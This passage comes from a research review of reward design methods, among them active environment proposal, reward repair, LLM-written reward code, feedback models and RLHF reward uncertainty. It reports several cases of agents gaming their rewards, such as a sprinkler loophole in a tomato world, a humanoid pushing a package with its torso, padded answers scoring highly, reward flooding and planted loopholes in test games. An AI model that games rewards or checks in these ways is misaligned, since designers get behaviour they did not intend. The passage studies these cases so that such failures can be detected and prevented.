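where w* holds the intended weights, M is an environment drawn from deployment, w is a reward drawn from the posterior after the designer has responded to all of 𝓜, and ξ(w, M) is the best trajectory for w in M.

The system can't compute this, because it knows neither the intended reward nor the deployment environments. He and Dragan therefore have it propose the environment with the highest expected information gain, the same criterion that active inverse reward design uses to choose a menu. It looks only one step ahead. In the lava example, before the designer has seen the second map, asking her about it would gain about 0.52 bits, compared with about 0.10 bits for requesting another reward for the grass map, so the system shows her the lava map.

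To work this out in full, the system would have to consider every reward the designer might state in response. He and Dragan simplify by assuming she will state exactly the reward she intends. In the lava example, this raises the estimated gain for the lava map to 0.59 bits and leaves the grass map at about 0.10, so the lava map still ranks higher. They report that the simplification worked well in their experiments, but it could favour the wrong environment when designers are especially likely to make mistakes.

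The system represents its posterior with a particle filter, which keeps a sample of 500 candidate rewards called particles. When the designer states a new reward, the system weights each particle by how likely that statement would be if the particle were the intended reward. It then draws a new sample in proportion to these weights, so copies of likely candidates replace unlikely ones. For each proposal, the system draws 64 possible environments at random and plans for every particle in each one. These 32,000 planning problems took about four minutes on a rented cloud machine.

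The designer can respond by writing a reward for the new environment alone, as in independent design, or by revising one reward to work in all the environments so far. A revised reward repeats much of what she already conveyed about the earlier environments, but the update wrongly treats this repeated information as new evidence.

An unfamiliar environment can also help the designer notice that her list of features is incomplete, which she could not easily learn from a question about weights. If she adds a feature for lava after seeing the lava map, the system recomputes the posterior from all her earlier rewards with the extra weight included. The driving experiments did not depend on this step because the reward already had six features.

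### Merging into traffic

In those experiments, a simulated car had to move into the leftmost of three lanes, past two other cars and two traffic cones. The six features measured:

- deviation from the target speed
- steering and acceleration effort
- distance from the target lane
- closeness to other cars
- closeness to cones
- driving beyond the edge of the road

The system could propose any of about 274,000 arrangements of cars and cones. He and Dragan compared the system with two simpler methods, one that picked an arrangement at random and one that picked the most "difficult" arrangement, where the cars and cones were closest to the simulated car.

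The first experiments used simulated designers. The system assumed β = 1, but the simulated designers had a β of at most 0.1, so they made more mistakes than the system expected. This is a harder test than in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, where the two values matched. Over nine rounds, from six random starting environments, the posterior led to less regret in deployment when the system chose environments for their information gain than when it used either alternative (p < 0.05). The posterior also did better than taking the designer's latest reward literally. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a fairly empty road with only two other cars, where the current reward led to a crash.

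He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts, all from their own institution, to design rewards for the driving they preferred. The experts had ten minutes to learn the features and completed four rounds with each method. Since nobody knew the experts' intended rewards, He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violation in the resulting behaviour: driving too fast, driving too slowly, accelerating or steering uncomfortably hard, hitting a car, hitting an object, leaving the road, and entering the wrong lane. They used these counts only for evaluation. The rewards from the information-gain method led to the fewest violations in deployment. The experts' ratings of what they saw also suggested that this method found more edge cases than picking difficult environments did.

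The "difficult" environments were often repetitive. They were crowded, but the car usually handled them well, probably because the experts' earlier rewards already covered such problems.

### Why near misses were useful

He and Dragan argue that the obvious alternative, searching for environments in which the car fails the most tests, would miss many of the best cases. In the environments that the experts rated as the clearest edge cases, the car passed all seven tests but still drove in ways they disliked. In several, it narrowly avoided a collision.

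Suppose every reward the system still considers plausible heavily penalises hitting another car, but the rewards differ in how much they penalise passing close to one. If the car can only hit the vehicle ahead or slow down, all these rewards favour slowing down, so the designer's answer will be predictable. If the car can also squeeze past with half a metre to spare, some rewards favour squeezing past and others favour slowing down, so her answer shows how she weighs safety against progress. A collision test cannot pick out this case, because neither of those options is a collision.

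The system searches for failures indirectly, by looking for environments where the plausible rewards lead to different behaviour. The current reward is only one of the plausible rewards, so the behaviour it produces there is likely to score poorly under some of the others, and quite possibly under the intended one.

Designers also have to think of fixed tests in advance, and none of the seven covered tailgating. Violating a test can also be the right choice, as when a driver brakes hard at the sight of an accident. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* found no comprehensive automatic framework for validating driving rewards, only a manual set of eight sanity checks. It suggests generating critical scenarios as a first step towards an automatic framework. He and Dragan's results suggest that designers should count more than crashes as critical.

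### The simulator has to contain the problem

He and Dragan's method works best when the development environments include everything that will appear in deployment. If the simulator has no lava, the system can't propose the lava map, and B stays at 0.40. Their driving experiment largely met this condition, because the deployment environments had the same kinds of objects as the development environments and a narrower range of starting positions for the other cars. The other cars drove at constant speed and could run into cones.

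The designer therefore no longer has to think of every situation while writing the reward, but someone has to think of every kind of object while building the simulator. A simulator with only cars and cones won't produce a pedestrian. This is still an improvement, because that simulator can produce hundreds of thousands of arrangements that no designer would check by hand.

### Later ways of finding revealing environments

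Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by regret instead of information gain, and ask for demonstrations instead of rewards. For each environment, their system finds the behaviour with the lowest expected regret across its posterior. It then selects the environment where this lowest regret is highest. On the lava map, the best choice before the designer has answered is to cross, with an expected regret of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points. On the grass map, the best choice is the dirt route, with an expected regret of 0.2, so the system would again show her the lava. A perfectly accurate answer about lava was also worth 0.8 points to the robot, so this rule, unlike information gain, measures a question's value in the designer's own units. It also avoids impossible environments, because no behaviour has regret when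 none can succeed.

In their maze task, an expert headed for the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava, and the system could move the walls between rounds. After three mazes, the system had located all three goals and most of the lava. Watching the expert in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal, and random mazes were sometimes unsolvable. The advantage was less consistent in continuous control tasks, which were scored on a scale where 100 is expert performance. In new mazes, the learned reward scored 71 when the system chose the training environments and 53 when they were random. With a simulated hopping robot, the scores were 52 and 56, so most of the benefit there came from seeing varied environments.

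*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where the reward is right but the agent learns the wrong goal. A simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese, which is almost always in the top-left corner during training, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the available reward, so ordinary training may not correct the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained the mouse against an adversary that favours mazes where the mouse's regret is highest.

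With randomly sampled mazes, the mouse learned the right goal only when about 10% of them had the cheese away from the corner, but with the adversary 1% was enough. The strongest adversary, which had access to the best possible score for each maze, still worked when only one maze in 100,000 had the cheese away from the corner. When the cheese was always in the corner in the training mazes, an adversary could help only if it could edit mazes in a way that moved the cheese. In a more complex task with keys and chests, one adversary did worse than random sampling because its estimates of regret were poor.

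Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in these rare mazes, but acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in exactly such cases. Assisted reward design does not need this assumption because the designer judges each new case. The two methods could complement each other, with an adversary finding rare situations and a person deciding what should happen in them.

Designers of language models often write their intentions as a specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for edge cases in such documents. They used language models to generate more than 300,000 requests that pit one value against another. In one, a user asks for a paragraph for a board meeting promising that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT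 costs, with no caveats. They then had twelve models answer the requests and looked for the requests on which the answers differed most.

Five of the models came from OpenAI, which had published a detailed specification for them. All five broke it, or came close enough for the judges to call the case ambiguous, on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1% of requests where the five disagreed strongly. If very different answers all fail, the specification may not allow any good answer, and Zhang and colleagues found contradictory principles in such cases. Disagreement between models serves much the same purpose here as disagreement between candidate rewards in He and Dragan's system. The judges were also language models, and any two agreed only about 70% of the time, partly because they interpreted the principles differently. The designers would still have to decide which answer they wanted.

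*Hack-Verifiable Environments (2026)* deliberately adds loopholes to text-based games so that researchers can check whether an agent uses them. This tests the agent's behaviour but cannot reveal flaws the researchers have not thought of.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method for learning the reward without a simulator. EARS makes up feature totals for pairs of outcomes, and a person picks the better outcome in each pair. For example, the person might compare one step on lava with three on dirt, without a map of either. Many of the made-up outcomes may be physically impossible, but the choices still show how the person weighs the features. Each pair differs in at most two features to keep the comparisons manageable. On simulated pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway driving, EARS matched or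 outperformed methods that learned from real trajectories. In these tests, the choices came from a known reward function or a language model, not from people.

EARS still needs lava to be on its list of features, which language models draw up from a description of the task and of what the agent can observe. It also never trains a policy while learning the reward, so nobody sees what the reward makes the agent do until the reward has been learned. In a boat race, a designer could sensibly answer every question about points and finishing times and still not discover that the boat will circle the same targets forever.

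## Repairing rewards, and writing them with language models

Unlike EARS, preference-based reward repair starts with the agent's behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues train a policy on the stated reward, ask a person to compare what it does with an alternative, learn a correction from her answers, and repeat. The corrected reward is

r̂(s, a, s′) = r̃(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

where r̃ is the stated reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in s′. The correction g is a neural network whose output is zero at the start. It sees the whole situation and not just the designer's features, so it can supply a term she left out.

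### Which behaviour to compare

Each comparison is between a trajectory from the newly trained policy and one from a reference policy, such as one that roughly imitates a few human demonstrations. Suppose the coffee robot can take any of 100 routes. The stated reward ranks the carpet first and the tiles second, but the designer likes the tiles best. The reference policy follows the wall, which she likes less than the tiles but more than the carpet.

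The robot trains and crosses the carpet, and she says she would rather it had followed the wall. The correction lowers the carpet route's score below the wall route's and changes nothing else, so after the next round of training the robot stays on the tiles. If the system had compared two random routes at a time, it would have needed 50 comparisons on average before one involved the carpet.

The rule can also stop too early. Suppose the best route runs through the garden, but the stated reward ranks it below the tiles. Once the robot takes the tiles, the designer always prefers them to the wall. The reward already ranks those two routes as she does, so the system makes no further correction and never tries the garden. Both examples follow small problems that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues constructed to show where their method succeeds and fails.

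### Lower the bad or raise the good?

One answer can support several corrections. If the stated reward gives the carpet 10 points and the wall 4, the system can match the designer's preference by lowering the carpet or by raising the wall. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that pays too much for something. They choose g to minimise

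L_pref + λ₁ · mean[g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ · mean[g(τ₊)²],

where g(τ) is the total correction along a trajectory τ.

The first term is small when the corrected reward makes the person's answers likely. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which she prefers the better of two trajectories with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in their total rewards. She would choose the better one 73% of the time if d were 1 and 95% if it were 3.

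The second term covers pairs that the stated reward ranked correctly, and penalises any change to the reward of either trajectory. The third covers pairs that it ranked wrongly, and penalises only changes to the reward of τ₊, the trajectory she preferred. Raising the wall's reward by 7 points would add 49λ₂ to the third term, while lowering the carpet's by 7 would add nothing. Both λs shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so enough evidence can still raise a reward that was too low.

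A grid world with tomatoes shows why these penalties matter. The agent should water every tomato, but one cell contains a sprinkler that makes them all look watered, and the stated reward depends on how they look. The reference policy waters only three. Without the penalties, the system raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, so the agent copied it and ignored the other tomatoes.

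### Repair against learning from scratch

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested repair on the tomato task and on three tasks that Liu and colleagues also used: traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose. After two corrections, repair scored well above every alternative on every task except traffic control, where it tied with learning a reward from scratch. No alternative had overtaken it on any task by the end. In repeated runs with nine random seeds, repair was significantly better than each alternative at some stage on every task except traffic control, and it was never significantly worse once the comparisons had begun.

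Learning from scratch was also less stable. After 1,800 comparisons in the tomato world, the learned reward function rewarded the agent for entering a tomato's cell rather than for watering each tomato once, so the agent stayed in a single cell.

Repair still needs many comparisons. A round used 361 comparisons each for the tomato world and traffic, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the pandemic. A program answered them all using the true reward, because collecting so many answers from experts would have been prohibitively expensive. That expense is also an obstacle to using the method. When the researchers doubled the noise in the answers, so that a comparison answered correctly 90% of the time was now answered correctly 75% of the time, performance in the tomato world fell.

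The method also needs a stated reward that carries some information. It failed in the tomato world when the researchers replaced the stated reward with a random neural network, and they recommend learning the reward from scratch in such cases. The reference policy mattered much less, and a random one worked about as well. In the glucose task, training a new policy on the repaired reward for much longer than policies were trained during repair led to worse behaviour. A reward can therefore agree with every comparison and still contain an error that further optimisation exposes.

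Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the rounds roughly halves the bound on average regret. The proof assumes that the true reward is linear in known features, and it applies to a variant that sometimes compares two other policies, the pair whose difference is most uncertain given the evidence so far. The researchers could not run this variant on their benchmarks because finding those policies there is intractable.

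For the tested version, a separate theorem shows that a policy that has stopped changing is at least as good as the reference policy. This holds if the answers contain no noise and reflect regret, and the system compares every possible pair of trajectories from the two policies. In the coffee example, the theorem guarantees a route no worse than the wall, but it doesn't guarantee the garden.

### From objectives to features to weights

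A neural correction is hard to read, so a designer may prefer a reward whose terms she can inspect. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives a procedure for building such a reward from a plain description of the task.

The designer lists what she wants and asks why each item matters. For a taxi, avoiding tolls matters because of cost, and avoiding traffic matters because of time. She keeps the underlying objectives and finds a way to measure each, such as dollars and seconds. Some objectives are harder to measure, and many measurements overlap, so she needs to decide which measurements to include.

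Shi and Knox treat this as a covering problem. The designer diagrams which outcomes cause which others and assigns each outcome a measurement cost. The reward covers an outcome if it measures that outcome directly, or if the outcome has causes on the diagram and the reward covers all of them. Suppose measuring passenger discomfort requires a survey and costs 10, while measuring its two causes, hard braking and sharp steering, costs 2 and 3. Measuring both causes covers discomfort at a total cost of 5. Shi and Knox prove that the lowest-cost cover is a minimum cut, which is the lowest-cost set of outcomes that blocks every path from a root cause to something the designer cares about. Standard algorithms can find it efficiently.

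The result depends on the diagram being correct. If potholes also cause discomfort and the designer forgets to draw them, the algorithm will treat discomfort as covered, and the taxi will have no incentive to avoid potholes. Replacing an outcome with its causes can also bring back the problems of reward shaping, which Shi and Knox criticise for building in people's ideas about how to do a task.

The last step finds the weights by asking the designer about invented trips. Suppose she values a minute at between $0 and $1. Asking whether she would pay $5 to save 10 minutes shows whether she values a minute at more or less than 50 cents. Seven such questions narrow the range to less than a cent. With n weights, the possible values form a region in n dimensions, and the system chooses each question so that the answer cuts the region near the middle. It needs on the order of n log(nR/ε) questions,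 where R is the size of the initial range and ε is the error the designer will accept.

Every question has two possible answers that both fit the previous ones, so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means the method cannot detect a mistake. Suppose a minute is worth 45 cents to the designer and she wrongly agrees to pay the $5. The system permanently rules out everything below 50 cents, and her later, correct answers can lower its estimate only to 50 cents. A Bayesian system would only have lowered the probability of 45 cents, and could have recovered. Shi and Knox assume an "oracle" that answers correctly, and they report no experiments.

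### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

A designer can also check a finished reward, whoever wrote it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. A simple score of this kind counts the pairs of behaviours on which the two rankings agree, subtracts those on which they disagree, and divides by the total number of pairs.

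The driving reward that deducted only 50 points for a collision ranks a completed trip first, a crash halfway second and staying parked last. A person would rank the parked car above the crash, so the two rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, which gives a score of 0.33. Raising the deduction to 300 points raises the score to 1, but a car that crashes on every second trip still gets as much reward as a parked one. The check would reveal this only if the person also ranked that mixture of trips.

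### Language models that write reward code

Most recent work on automated reward design uses a language model to write the rewards. In 2023, Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced Eureka, in which a language model reads a description of a task and writes several reward functions as code. Eureka trains a policy on each, keeps the best, and gives the model statistics about each part of the reward so that it can write a better batch. On standard simulated tasks, the resulting rewards matched or beat those written by experts. Eureka automates the designer's cycle of writing, training and editing without anyone watching how the trained policies behave.

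*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds video feedback to reward design. Its system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to split an instruction into subtasks and write candidate rewards. After training, the model examines videos of each policy, scores every subtask, explains what went wrong, and rewrites the subtasks and the reward code.

In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while maintaining contact. An early policy delivered the package every time, but did so by leaning the humanoid's torso against it. GPT-5 detected that the hands were barely touching the package, and changed the code so that moving it earned reward only while both hands were in contact. Over the rounds, the alignment score, a rating from 0 to 1 of how well the behaviour followed the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Eureka's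 humanoid threw the package and scored 0.28.

RDA and Eureka did similarly well on 12 tabletop tasks, with average alignment scores of 0.95 and 0.87. On four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, although Eureka completed the tasks slightly more often. The benchmarks' own human-written rewards scored 0.68 on the tabletop tasks and 0.25 on the humanoid ones. This comparison disadvantages the human designers, because the humanoid benchmark had no written instructions until Lee and colleagues supplied them. RDA took a lot of compute, with 40 training runs for every humanoid task (eight candidates in each of five rounds).

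A different language model, GPT-4.1, rated each policy's alignment from five videos. It may miss some of the same problems as GPT-5, and both judged the behaviour only against the instruction. Lee and colleagues let RDA revise the reward and the subtasks but not the instruction. If the instruction does not mention a vase in the humanoid's path, a policy that knocks it over can still get the highest rating. The designer no longer has to write a correct reward function, but the system now treats her instruction as correct and complete, as a literal robot treats its reward.

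### What a model's uncertainty is about

Some of these systems do track uncertainty. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, ask a language model for many versions of a reward and count how often each component appears. If a component appears in 8 of 10 versions, its uncertainty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The system uses these scores to discard redundant rewards before training, and gives less certain rewards more tuning attempts. A separate optimisation method sets the weights, because language models are poor at numerical search. Yang and colleagues report better rewards with less computation than earlier methods on 35 simulated tasks.

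This uncertainty measures whether the language model's versions of the reward agree with each other. In inverse reward design, a robot is unsure about lava because the designer's reward is compatible with many preferences about it. But if a language model leaves lava out of all ten versions, there is no lava component to be uncertain about.

*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes generated rewards as hypotheses to test. At several points in training, the system copies the partly trained policy, trains each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, and measures how well each copy does the task. Comparisons early in training were unreliable because a weak policy rarely reached the situations where the rewards differed.

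The best reward also changed during training. On a simulated robot-arm task, starting with an easy reward and switching to one closer to the real goal averaged a peak success rate of 0.389 over eight runs, compared with 0.215 for using the second reward throughout. Final success rates were 0.163 and 0.022, respectively. The runs varied too much for Wu and colleagues to claim a general advantage, and the best schedule differed between sets of rewards written by language models.

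These tests check whether a reward helps this learner at this stage. This is Singh and colleagues' problem of giving a limited agent a useful hint, with the fixed measure of success serving as fitness. If that measure omits something the designer cares about, the tests will favour rewards that omit it too.

Success measures can still expose many coding errors. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found two common faults in reward functions that a language model wrote in a single attempt. Some gave so much reward for intermediate steps that an agent could collect it without finishing the task, which they call reward flooding. Others relied on incorrect assumptions about the simulator, such as what a number in its output meant. Their system trains a policy briefly and warns the language model of possible flooding if the average reward is above 0.5 while fewer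 than 20% of attempts succeed. The model then revises its code.

On a task of finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time with no added reward and 97.6% with a revised one. On a harder task, revision raised success from 31.2% to 86.7%. But on a small map with lava, agents did best with no added reward, succeeding 64.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% with a reward written in a single attempt and 54.4% with a revised one. The lava results varied widely between runs.

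Much of the gain came from telling the model in advance which faults to avoid. Wang and colleagues gave the same advice to a model that wrote the reward only once and to one that revised it, and repeated the comparison with three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The warnings also did not work as intended on simulated running and hopping, which have no clear point of success. The method works best when a designer can already recognise success automatically, and in those cases it is easy to measure the disagreement between reward and success.

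### Reflecting before specifying

These systems have nothing reliable to optimise when a user cannot yet say what she wants. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) presents a chat system that helps her work it out. Its example is a small grid divided into four orchards, each belonging to one agent. A user watches one agent pick apples and has to teach it to behave respectfully.

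The system sorts more than 1,000 trajectories into clusters and shows her a typical one from each, so that she sees varied behaviour. She says whether the agent is being respectful and explains why in a few sentences. GPT-4 Turbo then suggests what she may be basing her answers on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and what else she could consider, such as whether it picks up litter. She can accept or reject these suggestions and revise her earlier answers. Finally, she judges the trajectories that are hardest for the system to classify. The conversation becomes part of the prompt for a language model that scores new behaviour.

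Twenty-one people used the system to define respect, and another nine used it for ethical decisions by self-driving cars. Their definitions varied widely, and Blair and colleagues report that the system captured them significantly more accurately than simpler systems did.

Unlike the questions about weights in earlier methods, this dialogue can add a feature that no one had listed, but it can also influence the user's answer. A user who adds litter to her definition may have remembered something she cares about, or may just find the suggestion reasonable. Even a perfect match to her final definition doesn't show which happened. If she is still forming her view, as Blair and colleagues expect, there may be no earlier intended reward to recover.

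### When a clarifying question is worth asking

Agents that write software or search the web receive vague requests all the time, and asking about every gap would soon exhaust the user. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained a language model to choose its questions. They took precise requests, had another model make them vague, and gave the precise versions to simulated users who could answer questions. The agent earned reward for completing the task, for following each user's preferences about being questioned, and for asking questions that took little effort to answer:

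- If every question had an answer in the precise request, the agent gained 0.05.
- For each question the user could not answer, it lost 0.1.
- For each question that would require the user to do further work, such as inspecting the code, it lost 0.5.

When trained agents had to find the parts of a program that needed changing, they scored 64.50 out of 100 on vague requests if they could ask questions and 44.11 if they could not. They also learned to ask questions when a request was vague and to proceed when it was precise.

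The next table gives results for vague requests on the same task, averaged over 20 kinds of simulated user. For example, some wanted no questions, and others would answer them only at the beginning. A session counts as low-effort if all its questions were easy to answer, but not if the agent gave a wrong solution without asking anything.

| Agent | Task score | Low-effort sessions | Preferences followed |
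|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.59 | 43.70% | 69.07% |
| Trained for task success only | 56.77 | 42.45% | 57.43% |
| Trained for all three | 56.26 | 75.55% | 89.26% |
| GPT-5, no added training | 55.83 | 36.60% | 12.96% |

Training the agent for task success alone improved its task score as much as training it for all three goals, but its questions remained as burdensome as before, and it became worse at respecting users' preferences. In a follow-up study, Sun and colleagues found that real users were also more satisfied with the agent on coding tasks when it had been trained for all three goals.

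In this training, the user always has a complete and correct request and only has to communicate it. That suits a programmer who knows which bug she means but has not described it fully, but it is less suitable for a reward designer, who may have left something out of her own idea of the task. The training would penalise a question about that omission because the precise request doesn't answer it, so if Alice had never thought about lava, her robot would lose 0.1 points for asking about it.

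## Stated rewards compared with demonstrations, comparisons and ratings

Writing a reward is only one of the ways in which a designer shows what she wants. She may also steer the robot by hand, pick the better of two routes, or reach for the off switch. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one formula for all of these. They treat each act as a choice from a set of options and match each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The person is more likely to choose an option if that behaviour earns more intended reward:

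P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))).

Here c is her choice, the sum runs over every option c′ in the set, r is the intended reward, ψ maps options to behaviour, and β is again the accuracy parameter. If an option could lead to several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.

Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential form. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best one on average. Of all the distributions over choices with that average shortfall, the exponential one has the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumptions about her.

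| What she does | Her options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two trajectories | The trajectories themselves |
| Demonstrates the task | Every trajectory she could have shown | The trajectories themselves |
| Pushes the robot to correct it | Every push she could have given | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
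| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot or carrying on as planned |
| Writes a reward | Every reward she could have written | What the robot does in training under that reward |

The last row is the model behind inverse reward design.

The formula treats switching a robot off as evidence about the reward its designer intended. Suppose Alice's robot is about to cross the lava, and reaching the other side is worth 4 points under all three candidate rewards. Crossing scores 4 under A and C, where lava is harmless, and −1 under B. Stopping scores 0. With β = 1, Alice would press the switch 73% of the time if she intended B and 2% of the time otherwise. If she presses it, the probability of B rises from 0.40 to about 0.96, so the robot will avoid lava elsewhere too.

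The robot has to guess what Alice's options were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead it to the wrong conclusion. If she had to switch the robot off because the park was closing, she could not have let it cross, and a robot that assumes she could will wrongly infer that she minds lava. Her choice of feedback is also informative, since pressing the switch instead of giving a gentle push suggests that stopping suited the situation better than a small correction.

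### What each kind of feedback reveals and costs

If a map has only two routes, demonstrating one of them gives the robot the same information as choosing it in a comparison. If the map has a hundred routes and the designer makes no mistakes, one demonstration gives as much information as 99 comparisons. Jeon and colleagues tested both kinds of feedback on coloured grids with a simulated person who never erred. Demonstrations helped most at the beginning, when the system had little information, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. Using both led to less regret than demonstrations alone, and reached that level with fewer questions than comparisons alone.

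Each demonstration compares only trajectories with the same starting point, which limits what demonstrations can reveal about the reward. Suppose every route from the kitchen crosses the same length of carpet. No demonstration from the kitchen can show whether the designer minds carpet, but she could show it by comparing a kitchen route with one that starts in the tiled hall. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can therefore leave less doubt about the reward than demonstrations or corrections. The proof applies to complete sets of feedback, but no designer has time to compare every pair of trajectories.

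A demonstrator also has to perform the task well. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi similarly note that people who advise a learning agent on its actions need to know a nearly optimal policy. Even a skilled demonstrator may neglect one thing while concentrating on another, as with the laptop in Merker and colleagues' coffee task. Choosing between two trajectories takes less skill, but each answer provides at most one bit of information.

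Praise and scolding are also hard for a robot to interpret. People react after a delay, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that a reaction may refer to one moment or to a whole sequence of actions. People also judge a robot against their expectations. If a robot usually spills the whole cup, its owner may praise it for spilling half, and a system that reads praise as a fixed amount of reward will learn that spilling half a cup is good. Jeon and colleagues instead interpret scolding as a preference for the behaviour the person expected.

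Ratings need similar care because raters can differ in strictness. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person sorts trajectories into grades using reward cutpoints. If the cutpoints are at rewards of 2 and 5, a trajectory worth 3 will probably get the middle grade. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, and the system can learn them. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) takes a simpler approach and fits the predicted reward directly to the rating. With this method, a strict rater and a lenient one would appear to want different things even if they wanted the same thing.

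Baur and colleagues compared what their system learned from each kind of feedback on small grid maps:

- Demonstrations made it confident about the reward along the expert's path, but left large areas uncertain.
- Comparisons covered more of the map, but the system sometimes gave a high reward to places that trajectories merely passed through often.
- Ratings identified the goal well and the ground around it poorly.
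- Stop signals, which a supervisor gives when behaviour has become bad enough, marked out the areas to avoid but gave little guidance on where to go.

Unlike demonstrations, comparisons and ratings, a stated reward lets the designer weigh every feature she has thought of in one step, but requires her to work out the trade-offs herself.

### RLHF fits one reward and trusts it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, usually relies on comparisons. People pick the better of two answers to the same request, so the options are the two answers, and each stands for itself. A neural network called the reward model learns to give answers scores that make those choices likely under the formula. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

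The scoring step allows for mistakes. If people contradict each other about a pair of answers, the reward model scores the two closer together. But it usually keeps only the scores that fit best. If 3 out of 4 people prefer one answer to another, the best fit with β = 1 puts that answer about 1.1 points ahead. If 300 out of 400 prefer it, the best fit is the same, although the evidence is much stronger. *RewardUQ* (2026) criticizes standard RLHF for neglecting the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

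The second step can then magnify an error. As Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, set it out, training maximises

average score − λ · D(new policy ‖ original policy),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(score / λ) and rescales. With λ = 0.5, an answer that the reward model overrates by 2 points becomes about 55 times as likely, relative to the alternatives, as it should be. It makes no difference whether the score rests on four labels or four hundred. RLHF treats the reward it has fitted much as a literal robot treats the reward its designer wrote.

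### Keeping the uncertainty

A common remedy is to train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and lower the score of any answer they disagree about. Researchers have used the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are special or limiting cases of

r̃ = −λ · ln E[exp(−r / λ)],

where the average E runs over the plausible scores r. The formula describes an adversary who may shift probability towards low scores but pays λ for each unit of divergence from the original probabilities. When λ is very large, the adversary can do nothing and r̃ is the average. When λ is close to zero, r̃ is the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², r̃ equals μ − σ² / (2λ).

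Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 5 points and the other two give it −5. The average is 3 and the lowest score is −5. The formula gives about 2.0 with λ = 10 and −3.4 with λ = 1. The bell-curve version gives a similar score at λ = 10, but at λ = 1 it gives −5.9, which is lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues recommend the bell-curve version as the default for small ensembles, though with five models the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%.

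They report no experiments of their own but cite earlier tests in which cautious rules reduced reward hacking. They also cite a finding that the members of an ensemble can share the same faults and so agree on the wrong score. *RewardUQ* compared several ways of estimating uncertainty and found that the model's size and starting point had the most effect on accuracy and calibration. Most earlier studies had started from general language models and would probably have done better with models already tuned to score answers.

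*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses only one reward model. Its example is a request for a brief, practical tip. A short, useful answer scores 8, and a long one full of buzzwords scores 20. GRPO, a popular training method, rates each answer relative to its group, whose average score here is 9. The useful answer therefore counts as slightly worse than average (−0.15) and the padded one as much better (+1.66), so training favours padding.

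Their reward model predicts a range for each score. The researchers use held-out data to set the ranges so that about 90% of the true ratings fall inside them. During training, answers with wider ranges count for less. If the variance from uncertainty is nine times the variance from real differences in quality, an answer's weight falls to a tenth.

Pan and colleagues then took the half of the test answers about which the model was most certain, and measured how much of the variation in their ratings it explained:

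| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best rival method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

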